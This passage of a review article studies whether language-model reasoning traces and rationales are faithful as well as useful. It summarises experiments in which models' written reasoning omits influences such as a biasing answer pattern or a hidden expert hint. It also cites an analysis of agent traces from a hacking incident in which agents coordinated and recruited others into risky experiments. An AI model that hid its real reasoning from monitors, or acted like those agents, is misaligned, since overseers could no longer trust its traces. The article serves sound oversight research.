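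Swapping a few traces in the training data lowered accuracy, but swapping more eventually raised it again. The researchers suggest that the traces' consistency matters more than their correctness. *Position* (2025), an opinion paper that discusses these experiments, likewise suggests that models may benefit from a consistent pattern in their training data. Another possibility is that writing a long trace gives a model more computation before it answers.

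*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a later study with some of the same researchers, found a different result for swapped traces. It used artificial word problems about quantities such as the number of organs in each animal in a habitat. Each problem has a complete record of which quantities depend on which others, so a program can check every step of a trace. The models trained on problems with up to 15 operations.

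The table gives accuracy in per cent for both studies. In the shuffled traces, the words and numbers in the first 30% of sentences are in random order, and the other sentences are unchanged.

| Traces in training | Mazes | Word problems, up to 15 operations | Word problems, exactly 15 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 87.6 | 24.7 |
| Correct | 79.9 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Swapped | 83.3 | 81.7 | 19.9 |
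| First 30% shuffled | – | 98.6 | 74.9 |

The models did slightly worse on word problems with swapped traces than with no traces, so the maze result doesn't show that irrelevant traces help in general. Puduppully and colleagues call swapped traces "pure ritual", which fits a model that writes them without benefit.

Shuffled traces helped, even though no trace from these models passed the checker. Unlike swapped traces, they keep names and numbers from the right problem, even in the scrambled part. The model may be using this information in a form that a person can't read, in which case the text can contribute to the answer without explaining it.

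Even models trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid ones. On problems with 23 operations, well beyond those in training, the model got 58.0% right, but 31.6% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace. About half of these traces had no errors in form or arithmetic. A reader could find the mistake, such as the use of a wrong quantity, only by checking each step against the problem.

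An invalid trace can still be faithful, however. In one of the problems, the number of manatees in a marsh and the number of salivary glands in a manatee are both 21. A model that added the number of manatees instead of the number of glands would still get the right total. Its trace would be mathematically wrong but might accurately describe what the model did. Puduppully and colleagues give this sort of reason for saying that their experiments don't measure faithfulness. The swapped traces are stronger evidence of unfaithfulness, because a search through one maze doesn't describe how to get through another.

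People may also be poor judges of how useful a trace is. Bhambri (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, fine-tuned LLaMA and Qwen models on four kinds of trace for answering questions. Traces from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, led to the best performance, but 100 participants rated them the hardest to interpret. Summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards and traces that a program had verified as correct were all easier to interpret but less useful. The ratings measure how readable a trace is, so they are little evidence of whether it is faithful.

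### When the reader is the explained model

The strongest reply to the structural argument is that a model can read its own rationale, as it does with a chain of thought. Replacing the explained model then also replaces the reader, so the score depends on the explained model. If the model is more accurate when it writes a chain of thought, writing it must have affected at least some of the answers. When a rationale helps a different reader, that doesn't show that it affected the explained model's answers.

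But the gain doesn't show that the text's meaning caused it. In the maze experiment, training on traces about other mazes raised accuracy by 73 points. This compares separately trained models, so it isn't strictly a utility score, but it shows how large a gain is possible when the stated reasoning is irrelevant.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) changed a model's written reasoning to see what its answers depended on. Suppose a shop has three boxes of twelve eggs and five eggs break. Asked how many are left, a model writes that 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 5 = 31, then answers 31.

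The experimenter can cut the text off after the first step and ask for an answer. If the model still answers 31, it may not have needed to write the second step. The experimenter can also insert a mistake, such as 3 × 12 = 38, and let the model continue. An answer of 33 would suggest that the model relied on the written number, while 31 would suggest that it had another way to reach the answer. The experimenter can also replace the reasoning with a row of dots of similar length to test whether the extra computation is enough.

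The model in that study relied on its reasoning much more for some tasks than for others. Filler dots did not improve its accuracy, so the benefit of its chains of thought didn't seem to come from extra length alone. This differs from the maze result, but the maze models had been trained on irrelevant traces, and the 2023 model had no comparable training with dots.

These tests can show that an answer depends on the text, but not that the text includes everything that influenced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested for such omissions. In one experiment, they started the prompt with several solved multiple-choice questions, with the choices reordered so that the correct answer was always "(A)". This made the models more likely to choose "(A)" on a new question, even when it was wrong. The models' chains of thought gave other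 reasons and generally didn't mention the pattern.

A chain of thought like this could pass all of Lanham and colleagues' tests. The pattern in the prompt might influence which argument the model writes, and the argument might then determine the answer. Cutting the argument short or inserting a mistake would change the answer, correctly indicating that the model relies on its stated reasoning. But the text would still omit why the model argued for "(A)". If "(A)" happened to be correct, the same chain of thought could also be useful.

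The models in both 2023 studies are now several generations old. Puduppully and colleagues cite a 2025 study of newer models, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, as evidence that important influences can still go unmentioned. They also cite an analysis, published in August 2026, of the agents involved in the hacking of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, used the agents' raw traces as evidence that agents had coordinated and recruited others into risky experiments.

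Puduppully and colleagues argue that such analyses assume at least a reliable correlation between traces and how the agents reached their decisions. They worry that a correlation found on familiar tasks may weaken on harder ones, as it did in their word problems. They don't deny that monitoring traces can be useful, and they caution against extrapolating from their own models, which have only 124 million parameters.

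They also tested whether a trace that looks well planned reflects planning. Their models usually calculated only the quantities a question required, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign that models plan ahead. But the training traces also contained only necessary steps. Every training question asked about the quantity at the end of the chain of calculations, so a model could produce the same traces without planning, by always calculating towards the end.

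To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity. On problems generated with 20 operations, the share of correct answers whose traces had unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In a version with more irrelevant information, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Most of the unnecessary steps belonged to the calculation for the original question. These increases show why changing the question can reveal more than reading the trace. They also weaken the case for planning, but don't rule it out, because more than 90% of the traces still had no unnecessary steps.

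### Computing the answer from the rationale alone

One way to make a rationale matter is to prevent the model from using anything else. In a *pipeline*, a first model writes or selects a rationale and a second model computes the answer from it. A second model that receives only the rationale can't bypass it. In some designs, including the one Kunz and colleagues used, the second model also receives the question, so it can ignore the rationale and answer from the question.

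For extractive rationales, the approach can work well. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, built a model that splits a document into sentences and tries to answer the question or judge the claim from each sentence separately. It gives the answer it is most confident in and presents the sentence behind that answer as the rationale. No part of the model reads the whole document before choosing, so the model has no opportunity to use the kind of code that Jethani and colleagues found.

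On FEVER, this model was 90.1% accurate, compared with 90.2% for a BERT model that saw the whole document. On MultiRC, a set of reading questions, it was 66.8% accurate, compared with 67.7% for BERT. The MultiRC result is surprising because annotators had marked at least two sentences as necessary for every question. The model both answered correctly and used a sentence that overlapped with the marked evidence only 23.3% of the time, although this figure varied widely between training runs. It was presumably using hints that didn't amount to a full argument. Its rationales could expose this problem because they were faithful at the level of sentences.

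Glockner and colleagues point out that the guarantee doesn't extend to individual words, since the model may have used only part of the sentence. The method also did badly on film reviews, where it reached 60.6% accuracy, compared with BERT's 90.1%. Reviews often contain both praise and criticism, so the model can find a convincing sentence for either answer.

Free-text pipelines have more trouble. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained one copy of T5 to write rationales from questions, without showing it the correct answers. A second copy answered from a rationale and the answer choices, without seeing the question. On the three-choice version of CoS-E, the second copy was right 84.8% of the time with human rationales but only 53.5% with the first copy's. A single T5 that answered directly from the questions was right about 69% of the time, so the pipeline did much worse despite having twice as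 many parameters.

One problem Wiegreffe and colleagues identify is that the model writing the rationale has to infer which answer to support, although it was never trained on the answers. When they instead used rationales from a T5 trained to produce answers and rationales together, the accuracy of the model reading them rose from 53.5% to 62.0%. On e-SNLI, accuracy rose only from 89.1% to 90.5%, perhaps because that dataset has many more training examples for each label.

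The other problem is that a rationale can be incomplete without its question, as the hamburger sentence is. Camburu and colleagues give the example "A woman is not a person", which could support either entailment or contradiction depending on the two sentences it explains. On the five-choice CoS-E, giving the second model the question as well as a human rationale raised its accuracy by 12.2 points. Annotators could write more self-contained rationales, but these would be less like ordinary explanations.

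A successful pipeline guarantees only that the second model used the rationale. The first model could still choose "have fun" because of its grammar and then write the sentence about a good time. The second model would base its answer on that sentence, but the sentence wouldn't explain why the first model argued for "have fun". The pipeline as a whole would then not be faithful, because the system effectively chose its answer in the first step.

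### Faithful but useless

A record of every calculation inside a neural network would be as faithful as any explanation could be. But it would be useless to almost any reader, because it would contain billions of numbers with no indication of what they meant.

Even a short and clear rationale has no utility if the reader is already certain of the right answer. The reader might still learn something about the model from it, but the utility score doesn't measure that.

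A faithful description of a shortcut can have very different utility on different datasets. A model might always choose "(A)" after seeing a prompt like Turpin and colleagues', and faithfully explain, "I chose (A) because it was correct in all the examples." Suppose a reader that normally gets 60% of three-choice questions right receives this rationale. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the three positions and the reader follows the shortcut, its accuracy falls to 33%, for a utility of −27 points. If it ignores the rationale, the utility is zero. If every correct answer in the test happens to be "(A)", following the same, equally faithful rationale raises accuracy to 100%, for a utility of +40 points.

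The T5 models that Wiegreffe and colleagues trained to answer and explain together may be a real example of faithful rationales with no utility. Their rationales had negative utility on both e-SNLI and CoS-E, yet the models did well on two tests of whether a model's rationales are connected to its answers. One was the noise experiment. The other checked whether the input words that most influenced the answer also influenced the rationale. A faithful rationale should pass both tests, but an unfaithful one could too, for example if a model used the same words to choose an answer and then to invent a reason for it.

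## Do usefulness and faithfulness scores agree in experiments?

To test whether useful rationales tend to be faithful, researchers have to score the same explanations for both qualities. Dhaini and colleagues did this in their 2026 study of explanations in prompts.

Each prompt contained six solved examples with explanations, followed by a new question without one. The researchers could swap one set of explanations for another and measure the change in accuracy on the new questions. They tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The six benchmarks were ECQA, e-SNLI, SNARKS (picking the sarcastic sentence from two nearly identical ones), GSM8K (school maths problems), a set of true-or-false Boolean expressions, and a set of questions about what caused an event in a short story. All the solved examples were questions the model had got wrong without examples, because earlier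 work suggested that these would help it avoid similar errors.

The explanations came from three sources. The model being tested wrote *self-explanations* of three short steps. GPT-4o mini or o3-mini, a small reasoning model, wrote *external* explanations of the correct answer. ECQA and e-SNLI also supplied human explanations.

### The most useful explanations came from elsewhere

The table gives average accuracy in per cent when the researchers chose the examples at random.

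| Benchmark | No explanations | Self | Human | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 79.1 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 |
| e-SNLI | 72.4 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 60.8 |
| SNARKS | 58.7 | 55.6 | – | 80.1 | 81.4 |
| Boolean | 67.1 | 87.7 | – | 90.0 | 91.6 |
| Causal judgment | 61.9 | 65.0 | – | 65.0 | 65.4 |
| GSM8K | 72.4 | 69.0 | – | 76.8 | 76.5 |
| Average | 68.6 | 70.6 | – | 77.0 | 75.6 |

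External explanations raised average accuracy by 8.4 and 7.0 points, compared with only 2.0 for self-explanations. An explanation by o3-mini would match how Mistral 7B works only by coincidence, so the explanations least likely to be faithful were the most useful overall.

Nearly all of the external explanations' advantage, however, comes from SNARKS and the Boolean expressions. On the other four benchmarks, GPT-4o mini's explanations raised accuracy by an average of 1.5 points and o3-mini's lowered it by 1.3. Self-explanations lowered accuracy on four of the six benchmarks, and their average gain comes entirely from the Boolean expressions.

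It is also unclear how much it mattered which model wrote an explanation. GPT-4o mini was both an external explainer and one of the tested models, so it was tested with its own explanations in two formats. On SNARKS, it got 51.2% right with its three-step self-explanations and 80.5% with its concise "external" ones. On the other five benchmarks, its scores with the two formats were within about 2 points of each other.

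The instructions may have contributed too. In the template for self-explanations, the model is told to answer and then explain, while in a published prompt with external explanations it is told to explain first, which lets it use its own text as a chain of thought. This seems to help on SNARKS and the Boolean expressions, where prompting for step-by-step reasoning without any examples beat plain examples by 16.5 and 13.5 points respectively. Some of the apparent utility of the external explanations could therefore come from the model's own reasoning.

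The researchers told the external explainers to write a single sentence without hinting at the label, but only on e-SNLI. This may be why human explanations, which usually give the label away, did best on e-SNLI.

### Choosing the most faithful self-explanations

Dhaini and colleagues used two automated metrics to score the faithfulness of each model's self-explanations. To see how faithfulness related to utility, they then filled the prompts with the six highest-scoring or the six lowest-scoring explanations instead of six random ones.

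In one metric, the *flip test*, the model edits its explanation as little as possible to make it support a different answer. For example, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" might become "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates an upset stomach". The model then answers the question in a new session, with the edited explanation in its input. If it switches to the intended answer, "indigestion", the original explanation counts as faithful.

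The other metric, a *composite score* from 0 to 1, averages three tests. A looser flip test counts any change of answer. In a question test, the model writes at least five questions from the explanation and then judges whether the explanation contains enough information to answer them. In a deletion test, the model names the five words that mattered most, and should report that it has too little information once those words are deleted.

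The next table gives accuracy with randomly chosen self-explanations, and the change in percentage points from choosing by each metric.

| Benchmark | Random | Most faithful, composite | Most faithful, flip | Least faithful, composite | Least faithful, flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 75.3 | +1.2 | +2.2 | −15.5 | +4.6 |
| e-SNLI | 71.1 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +2.4 | −3.6 |
| SNARKS | 55.6 | −0.4 | +3.9 | +0.8 | +10.9 |
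| Boolean | 87.7 | −0.8 | +0.2 | −3.2 | +2.3 |
| Causal judgment | 65.0 | −1.7 | −1.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| GSM8K | 69.0 | +7.3 | −0.3 | −4.8 | −38.3 |
| Average | 70.6 | +1.0 | +0.9 | −3.5 | −4.1 |

Choosing the most faithful explanations raised accuracy in about half of the 24 combinations of four models and six benchmarks (11 under the composite score and 13 under the flip test). In the bottom row, faithful explanations appear to help slightly and unfaithful ones to hurt, but the rows above it don't support that pattern.

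A few extreme results determine the averages. On GSM8K, choosing by the flip test raised Llama 70B's accuracy by 37.1 points and lowered Mistral 7B's by 40.5. Choosing by the composite score raised Llama 70B's accuracy on the same benchmark by 35.0 points, and without that result the average change would be −0.5 points instead of +1.0.

Part of Llama 70B's gain only made up for the harm done by random self-explanations. It got 71.8% of the GSM8K questions right with plain examples, 55.2% with random self-explanations, and 90.2% or 92.3% with the most faithful ones, depending on the metric. Mistral 7B got 44.8% right with plain examples, but only 8.2% when the same examples came with explanations chosen for their flip-test scores, so the faithfulness score did not predict the drop in accuracy.

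The harm from the least faithful explanations is just as uneven. Under the flip test, it comes entirely from GSM8K, where accuracy fell for all four models. The selected examples did not cause the drop, since accuracy was 76.6% when they were paired with GPT-4o mini's explanations instead. On the other five benchmarks, choosing the least faithful explanations raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 points, compared with 1.1 points for the most faithful ones.

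Under the composite score, the largest loss was on ECQA, where Llama 8B fell from 78.0% to 23.0%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Without that result and GSM8K, the average loss shrinks to half a point.

### Better explanations or better examples?

Choosing an explanation also means choosing the question that it explains. Dhaini and colleagues provide a way to separate these effects, because they also ran the selected examples without explanations. Their published averages give this comparison, in per cent:

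| Examples | Without explanations | With self-explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.6 | 70.6 | +2.0 |
| Most faithful, composite | 71.3 | 71.6 | +0.3 |
| Most faithful, flip | 71.1 | 71.5 | +0.4 |

The selected questions made better examples even without the explanations. The right-hand column shows predictive utility as the study defines it, and by that measure the explanations rated most faithful were less useful than random ones.

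This leaves little reason to think that the one-point gain came from faithfulness. But it isn't good evidence that faithfulness reduces utility. Most of the difference comes from the Boolean expressions, and with random self-explanations the standard deviation across five runs of the same model and benchmark averaged 4.2 points.

### Explanations of other questions

Dhaini and colleagues also tested whether an explanation has to fit its example. They kept the examples with the highest composite scores but shuffled the explanations among questions from the same benchmark. Average accuracy fell by 3.8 points for self-explanations, 5.2 for human explanations, 10.2 for GPT-4o mini's and 6.4 for o3-mini's. External explanations from a different benchmark lowered accuracy by 7.5 points.

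For each source, accuracy was lower with shuffled explanations than with the same examples and no explanations. This differs from the maze experiment, in which models trained on traces of other mazes did very well. Those models had thousands of training examples from which to learn how to handle an irrelevant trace, while a prompted model has only the six examples in its prompt.

Less related explanations didn't always hurt performance more. On e-SNLI, shuffling GPT-4o mini's explanations across examples lowered performance by 16.2 points, but replacing them with its explanations of ECQA questions lowered it by only 11.3. On ECQA, shuffling lowered performance by 12.4 points and substituting e-SNLI explanations lowered it by 8.1. Perhaps an explanation of another e-SNLI pair can support the wrong label, whereas a remark about everyday knowledge doesn't favor any label.

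Relevance to the question clearly matters for utility, then. But external explanations are relevant without being faithful, so this test says little about faithfulness.

### What the faithfulness scores measured

There are three reasons to doubt that the study measured the relationship between utility and faithfulness in the ordinary sense.

The most basic problem is that the explanations didn't explain the models' answers. Every example was a question that the model had got wrong, and the researchers had the model write a new self-explanation for the gold label. If a model answered "indigestion" to the hamburger question, its self-explanation in the prompt would support "have fun", an answer it never gave. That text couldn't be an account of how the model chose "indigestion", however it scored on the metrics.

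The researchers rewrote the self-explanations to fit the gold label so that they could be compared fairly with human and external explanations, which also supported that label. The rewriting also made the explanations more useful. In a separate comparison on five benchmarks, rewriting randomly chosen self-explanations this way raised accuracy by 4.7 points on average. On ECQA, however, it lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, and Llama 8B's accuracy fell to 23.0% only with the rewritten explanations.

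The metrics also overlap with utility. The flip test measures whether the model follows an edited explanation, and a model that follows explanations will tend to benefit from good ones. A model that adopted the conclusion of any text in its input would pass the flip test every time, even if it had originally chosen "have fun" because of its grammar. The overlap is partial, because the flip test uses an explanation of the question being answered and the utility test uses explanations of other questions. But the overlap should still push the two scores towards agreement, which makes their weak relationship more striking.

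The composite score also includes a flip test. Its question test has a different problem, because it barely involves the model's answer. A model might write the question "What does eating a hamburger with friends usually indicate?" from the hamburger sentence. The sentence answers that question regardless of what led the model to its choice.

The third reason is that the metrics disagreed with each other on 50.4% of the explanations. For this comparison, Dhaini and colleagues classified roughly the top quarter of explanations by composite score as faithful and the rest as unfaithful. They conclude that nobody should treat any single metric as the ground truth.

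That figure needs some care because two metrics can rank explanations identically and still disagree often if one is much stricter. On GSM8K, the composite score accepted an average of 119 explanations per model that the flip test rejected, and the reverse happened only 10 times. For Mistral 7B, the composite score accepted at least 158 of the 250 explanations, far more than a quarter, which means many must have tied at the cut-off. Different strictness could account for much of the disagreement there.

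A difference in strictness can't explain all of the disagreement. Of GPT-4o mini's 168 e-SNLI explanations, 42 passed only the composite score and 39 passed only the flip test, so the two metrics were about equally strict. They disagreed on 48% of the explanations. Two equally strict but unrelated metrics would disagree on at most half, so these two agreed at best slightly more often than they would by chance.

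### Does accuracy track faithfulness?

Other studies compare faithfulness with the model's accuracy. Accuracy differs from utility, since a model can be very accurate without gaining anything from its reasoning. It is still relevant because people may assume that a model that reasons its way to correct answers must be describing its reasoning correctly.

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tests this with 7,186 questions in seven areas, including maths, code and law. It defines faithfulness by two conditions. A model's reasoning and answer must be *consistent*, meaning they support the same conclusion unless the text openly explains a change of position. The reasoning must also have *causal influence*, meaning that different reasoning leads to a different conclusion.

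The researchers first record the model's ordinary reasoning and answer. They then ask the question again, insert flawed reasoning at the start of the model's thinking, and let the model continue. They count only cases where the inserted reasoning supports a different conclusion from the model's original one. OpenAI's o3 wrote the flawed reasoning and identified the conclusion that each part of a response supported.

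In the egg problem, a model originally reasons that 31 eggs are left. The inserted text claims that 3 × 12 = 38, which leaves 33. If the original response was consistent, the definition gives these results:

| What the model does next | Consistent | Influenced | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 38 and answers 33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons its way to 33, but answers 31 | No | Yes | No |
| Uses 36 without comment and answers 31 | No | No | No |
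| Points out the mistake and answers 31 | Yes | No | No |

The last row shows a weakness in the definition, which rewards going along with an error over openly correcting it. A model that catches the mistake and points it out may be describing its reasoning perfectly, but it fails because its conclusion didn't change.

Across 12 open reasoning models, 49.7% of responses were unfaithful by this definition, mainly because of inconsistency after the insertion. Faithfulness scores ranged from 26.1% for Magistral Small to 73.3% for Qwen3 32B, and were lowest for code (24.2%) and maths (28.1%). Han and colleagues suggest that strict tasks force a model to correct an error before it can finish, and that models often do this without mentioning it.

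The researchers compared accuracy with faithfulness using one pair of scores for each model on each task. Some models are better than others at everything, and some tasks are easier, so they controlled for both. They then tested whether a model that was more accurate than expected on a task was also more faithful than expected on it. The correlation was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31), which is no evidence of a link but doesn't rule out a moderate one. Because the comparison uses averages, it can't show whether a model's correct answers are more faithful than its wrong ones.

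Training for correct answers may even cause usefulness and faithfulness to diverge. In two families of 7-billion-parameter models, versions trained on written-out reasoning scored 60.1% and 61.4% for faithfulness. Adding reinforcement learning, which mainly rewarded correct final answers and proper formatting, lowered the scores to 46.3% and 50.9%.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compare individual responses, with a very different measure. A language model first works out which earlier steps each step of a chain of thought needs as logical support. The researchers then measure how much the model's predictions of each step, and of the answer, depend on the steps before it:

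*unfaithfulness = dependence beyond the supporting steps / total dependence on earlier steps*

In the egg example, the answer 31 needs support only from the step 36 − 5 = 31. If removing "3 × 12 = 36" still changes the model's prediction of the answer, the prediction depends on a step that the stated logic doesn't require. If the earlier steps provide 10 bits of information about what follows, and 8 of these come from supporting steps, the unfaithfulness score is 2/10, or 20%.

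As a check, the researchers told Qwen3 30B that an expert had endorsed a certain answer and instructed it not to mention this. Unfaithfulness at the answer rose, as it should, but only slightly, from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by similar amounts on two other datasets. All the score's terms take the question as given, so it isn't designed to measure directly how much a model relies on a clue in the question.

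Liu and colleagues compared right and wrong responses using Cliff's δ, which is 1 if every wrong response has a higher unfaithfulness score than every right one, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 if neither group tends to score higher. For Qwen3 30B, δ for whole responses was 0.19 and 0.15 on two maths datasets and −0.18 on questions that combine several facts. For the answer step alone, the signs were reversed. Four other models showed no consistent pattern either.

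The measure did correlate with the model's uncertainty. For Qwen3 30B, the rank correlation between unfaithfulness at the answer and uncertainty about the answer was between 0.60 and 0.80. A model may therefore rely on unstated connections when it is unsure, without consistently being wrong more often.

These two studies define faithfulness very differently, so their agreement is some evidence that it isn't closely linked to accuracy. But each study might have found a weak link only because its measure of faithfulness is poor.

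### Testing a faithfulness metric

The same ambiguity appeared in earlier work on images. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Fel, Colin and colleagues showed people heat maps of the image regions that mattered most to a classifier, then asked them to predict its decisions on new images. The usual faithfulness metrics for heat maps were poor predictors of which maps helped people. This could mean that faithful explanations are unhelpful, or that the metrics fail to identify the faithful ones. The classifiers are now outdated, and the experiment tested whether the maps helped people predict the classifier's decisions rather than the correct labels.

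Testing whether usefulness and faithfulness scores agree requires explanations whose faithfulness is known in advance. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) create such explanations in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* by editing facts stored in models. For the question "Is Paris the capital of France?", they edit one version of a model to treat Berlin as the capital and another to treat London as the capital. Both versions should answer "No", but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is therefore faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second.

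Unlike in the hamburger example, the experimenter here knows each model's reasons. A good metric should give the higher score to the explanation that matches the model. The share of pairs in which it does so is its *diagnosticity*:

*diagnosticity = pairs where the faithful explanation scores higher / all pairs*

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and combining several facts. Random guessing would score 0.5, and no metric beat that across all the tasks and models. The most reliable metric rewords a chain of thought and checks that the answer stays the same. It was significantly better than guessing in five of its eight tests, with scores from 0.51 to 0.61. Replacing the reasoning with dots, one of Lanham and colleagues' tests, scored 0.82 for Qwen on fact-checking but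 0.28 for Gemma.

Simulatability did far worse, with scores between 0.005 and 0.077. This is probably because it can't distinguish the two explanations, rather than because it prefers unfaithful ones. The formula counts a tie as a failure, and simulatability produces many ties because the reader's prediction is either right or wrong. For example, a reader will predict "No" whether told that the capital is Berlin or London. A version that asks about related questions, such as the Normalized Simulatability Gain in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, could in principle do better, since only one of the two models should say that Berlin is the capital.

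Ties also complicate the researchers' finding that continuous metrics are better than yes-or-no ones. For Qwen on fact-checking, the test with dots scored 0.008 as a yes-or-no metric and 0.824 as a continuous one. Much of that improvement may come simply from breaking ties.

The edits are another weak point. If an edit worked, the model should assign a higher probability to the matching explanation than to the other one. It almost always did for fact-checking, but less than half the time for analogies. On the analogy task, the explanation the researchers called faithful may often have been the unfaithful one, so a low score is weak evidence that a metric is bad. In the main experiments, the researchers also made the edits by adding new facts to the prompt, and used explanations written to reflect those facts. Faithfulness to this kind of reasoning may be easier or harder to detect than faithfulness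 in general.

### What a weak metric does to the comparison

A metric's diagnosticity limits what anyone can learn by comparing its scores with utility. Suppose that the more faithful explanation in each pair really is more useful, by 10 points on average. An experimenter uses a metric with diagnosticity *d* to pick the more faithful one. The metric picks correctly with probability *d* and gains 10 points, and picks wrongly with probability 1 − *d* and loses 10. If its mistakes have nothing to do with usefulness, then:

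*measured difference = (2d − 1) × true difference*

The rewording test had a diagnosticity of about 0.56 on fact-checking. With that value, a true difference of 10 points would appear as only 1.2 points, which would be easy to miss given the variation in Dhaini and colleagues' results. At 0.5, it would disappear completely, and below 0.5 it would change sign. So the small average effects in that study can't show that faithfulness and utility are unrelated. (Zaman and Srivastava didn't test either of its metrics, so their diagnosticity is unknown.)

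An experiment could also err in the other direction and show a positive link between faithfulness scores and utility even if faithfulness made no difference. This could happen if the metric tends to give a higher score to whichever explanation steers the model more strongly, as a flip test might.

Researchers can avoid the metrics by using edited models, but only if the models write their own explanations. Each of the ready-made Berlin and London explanations is faithful to one model and unfaithful to the other, so with an outside reader, the faithful and unfaithful explanations must have the same average utility. When Zaman and Srivastava had Qwen write its own explanations, those for the analogy and counting tasks often failed to mention the edited facts.

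## When is usefulness evidence of faithfulness?

Four changes bring a usefulness test closer to a test of faithfulness. First, the reader predicts the explained model's answers instead of the gold labels, which would be the same however the model worked. Second, the predictions are about counterfactual inputs, so that a reader can't succeed just by repeating an answer that the explanation leaked. For example, Zaman and Srivastava's Berlin and London models give the same answer about Paris, but a question about Berlin would distinguish them. Third, the baseline reader also sees the model's original answer, which by itself can reveal a lot about how the model will treat similar inputs. Fourth, the experimenter compares the explanation with one that another model wrote for the same answer, since any sensible remarks about the question might help a reader.

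### Predicting answers to related questions

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) made the first two changes. (A different Chen led the work on REV.) They tested whether an explanation of one answer lets people correctly infer the model's answers to other questions, a property they call *counterfactual simulatability*.

In one example, GPT-4 was asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. It said yes, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. Anyone who read this would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said that it isn't. The explanation is sensible and supports the gold label, so it could score well on both plausibility and utility even though it misleads readers about how GPT-4 will answer a related question.

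For each explanation, language models wrote up to ten follow-up questions. Three crowd workers then judged whether the original question, answer and explanation together implied an answer to each one. The researchers discarded follow-ups with no implied answer and computed:

*precision = follow-ups where the implied answer matches the model's / follow-ups with an implied answer*

They also measured *generality*, one minus the average similarity between the remaining follow-ups. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it implies answers to a wider range of questions. The two measures were almost uncorrelated, so an explanation that covers many questions isn't necessarily right about them.

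On StrategyQA, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4. Chen and colleagues checked the test by making a model argue for the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. The test can therefore detect an explanation that supports an answer the model didn't give.

Precision had almost no correlation with people's ratings of plausibility (0.012), while the raters' agreement with each other was 0.388. Chen and colleagues point out that training models to write explanations that people like may therefore not improve precision.

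### What the reader already knows

Precision has no baseline, so it is unclear how much of an 80% score on yes-or-no questions comes from the explanation. Predictions based on the original answer alone might score almost as high. For example, a model that says eagles can fly will probably say that sparrows can, whatever reason it gives.

Predictions can also depend on knowledge that the explanation doesn't contain. In an example from Chen and colleagues' prompts, a model reasons that a bee hummingbird weighs about 2 grams and a pea about 1 gram, so the bird could not balance a scale with a single pea on it. The follow-up question is whether a pea could balance a scale with a dollar bill on it. The expected prediction is yes, since a dollar bill also weighs about 1 gram.

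But the explanation doesn't mention dollar bills. If the model's estimate of a bill's weight were half a gram, it would answer no even though it compared weights exactly as it had described, and the test would count that answer against the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses the example to argue that follow-ups too far from the original question mainly test the model's world knowledge.

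Chen and colleagues recognized that a judge may mispredict a model's answer because the two know different things. For example, a model that claims omnivores can use chopsticks but doesn't know that pigs are omnivores can deny that pigs use chopsticks without contradicting itself. Checking what the model knew for every follow-up would take too long, so they told judges to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant and to fill any gaps with human knowledge. This makes the judgments more uniform, but a wrong prediction can still be due to a difference in knowledge.

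Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing baseline of predictions made without an explanation. On StrategyQA, people and two language models, one stronger than the other, predicted a model's answer to a follow-up question, first from its answer to the original question and then with its explanation as well. Explanations improved the predictions of the people and both language models. On average, the weaker language model gained about 30 percentage points and the stronger one about 15.

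These gains may come partly from the model guessing more often. On one type of follow-up, the weaker language model was right only 40.5% of the time without explanations, below the 50% expected from guessing. It was allowed to respond that it couldn't infer an answer, which presumably counted as wrong. If so, an explanation that only led it to guess more often would have raised its score.

The gains also depended on how the researchers wrote the follow-ups. Some were small edits, such as changing "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" to ask about a sports car, or "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?". Others added background facts. Replacing a term usually produced the largest gains for the weaker reader, while changing a word like "all" worked better for the stronger reader. The stronger reader had less to gain from explanations when facts were added, because it already predicted 62.7% of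 those answers without one. A gain in simulatability therefore depends on the reader and the set of questions.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* makes all four changes and keeps the counterfactual inputs close to the original. The inputs come from seven datasets. Six contain records to classify by, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, an employee will leave soon, or a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994. The seventh contains moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. The researchers turned each record into a short description, then asked a model to classify it and explain its answer.

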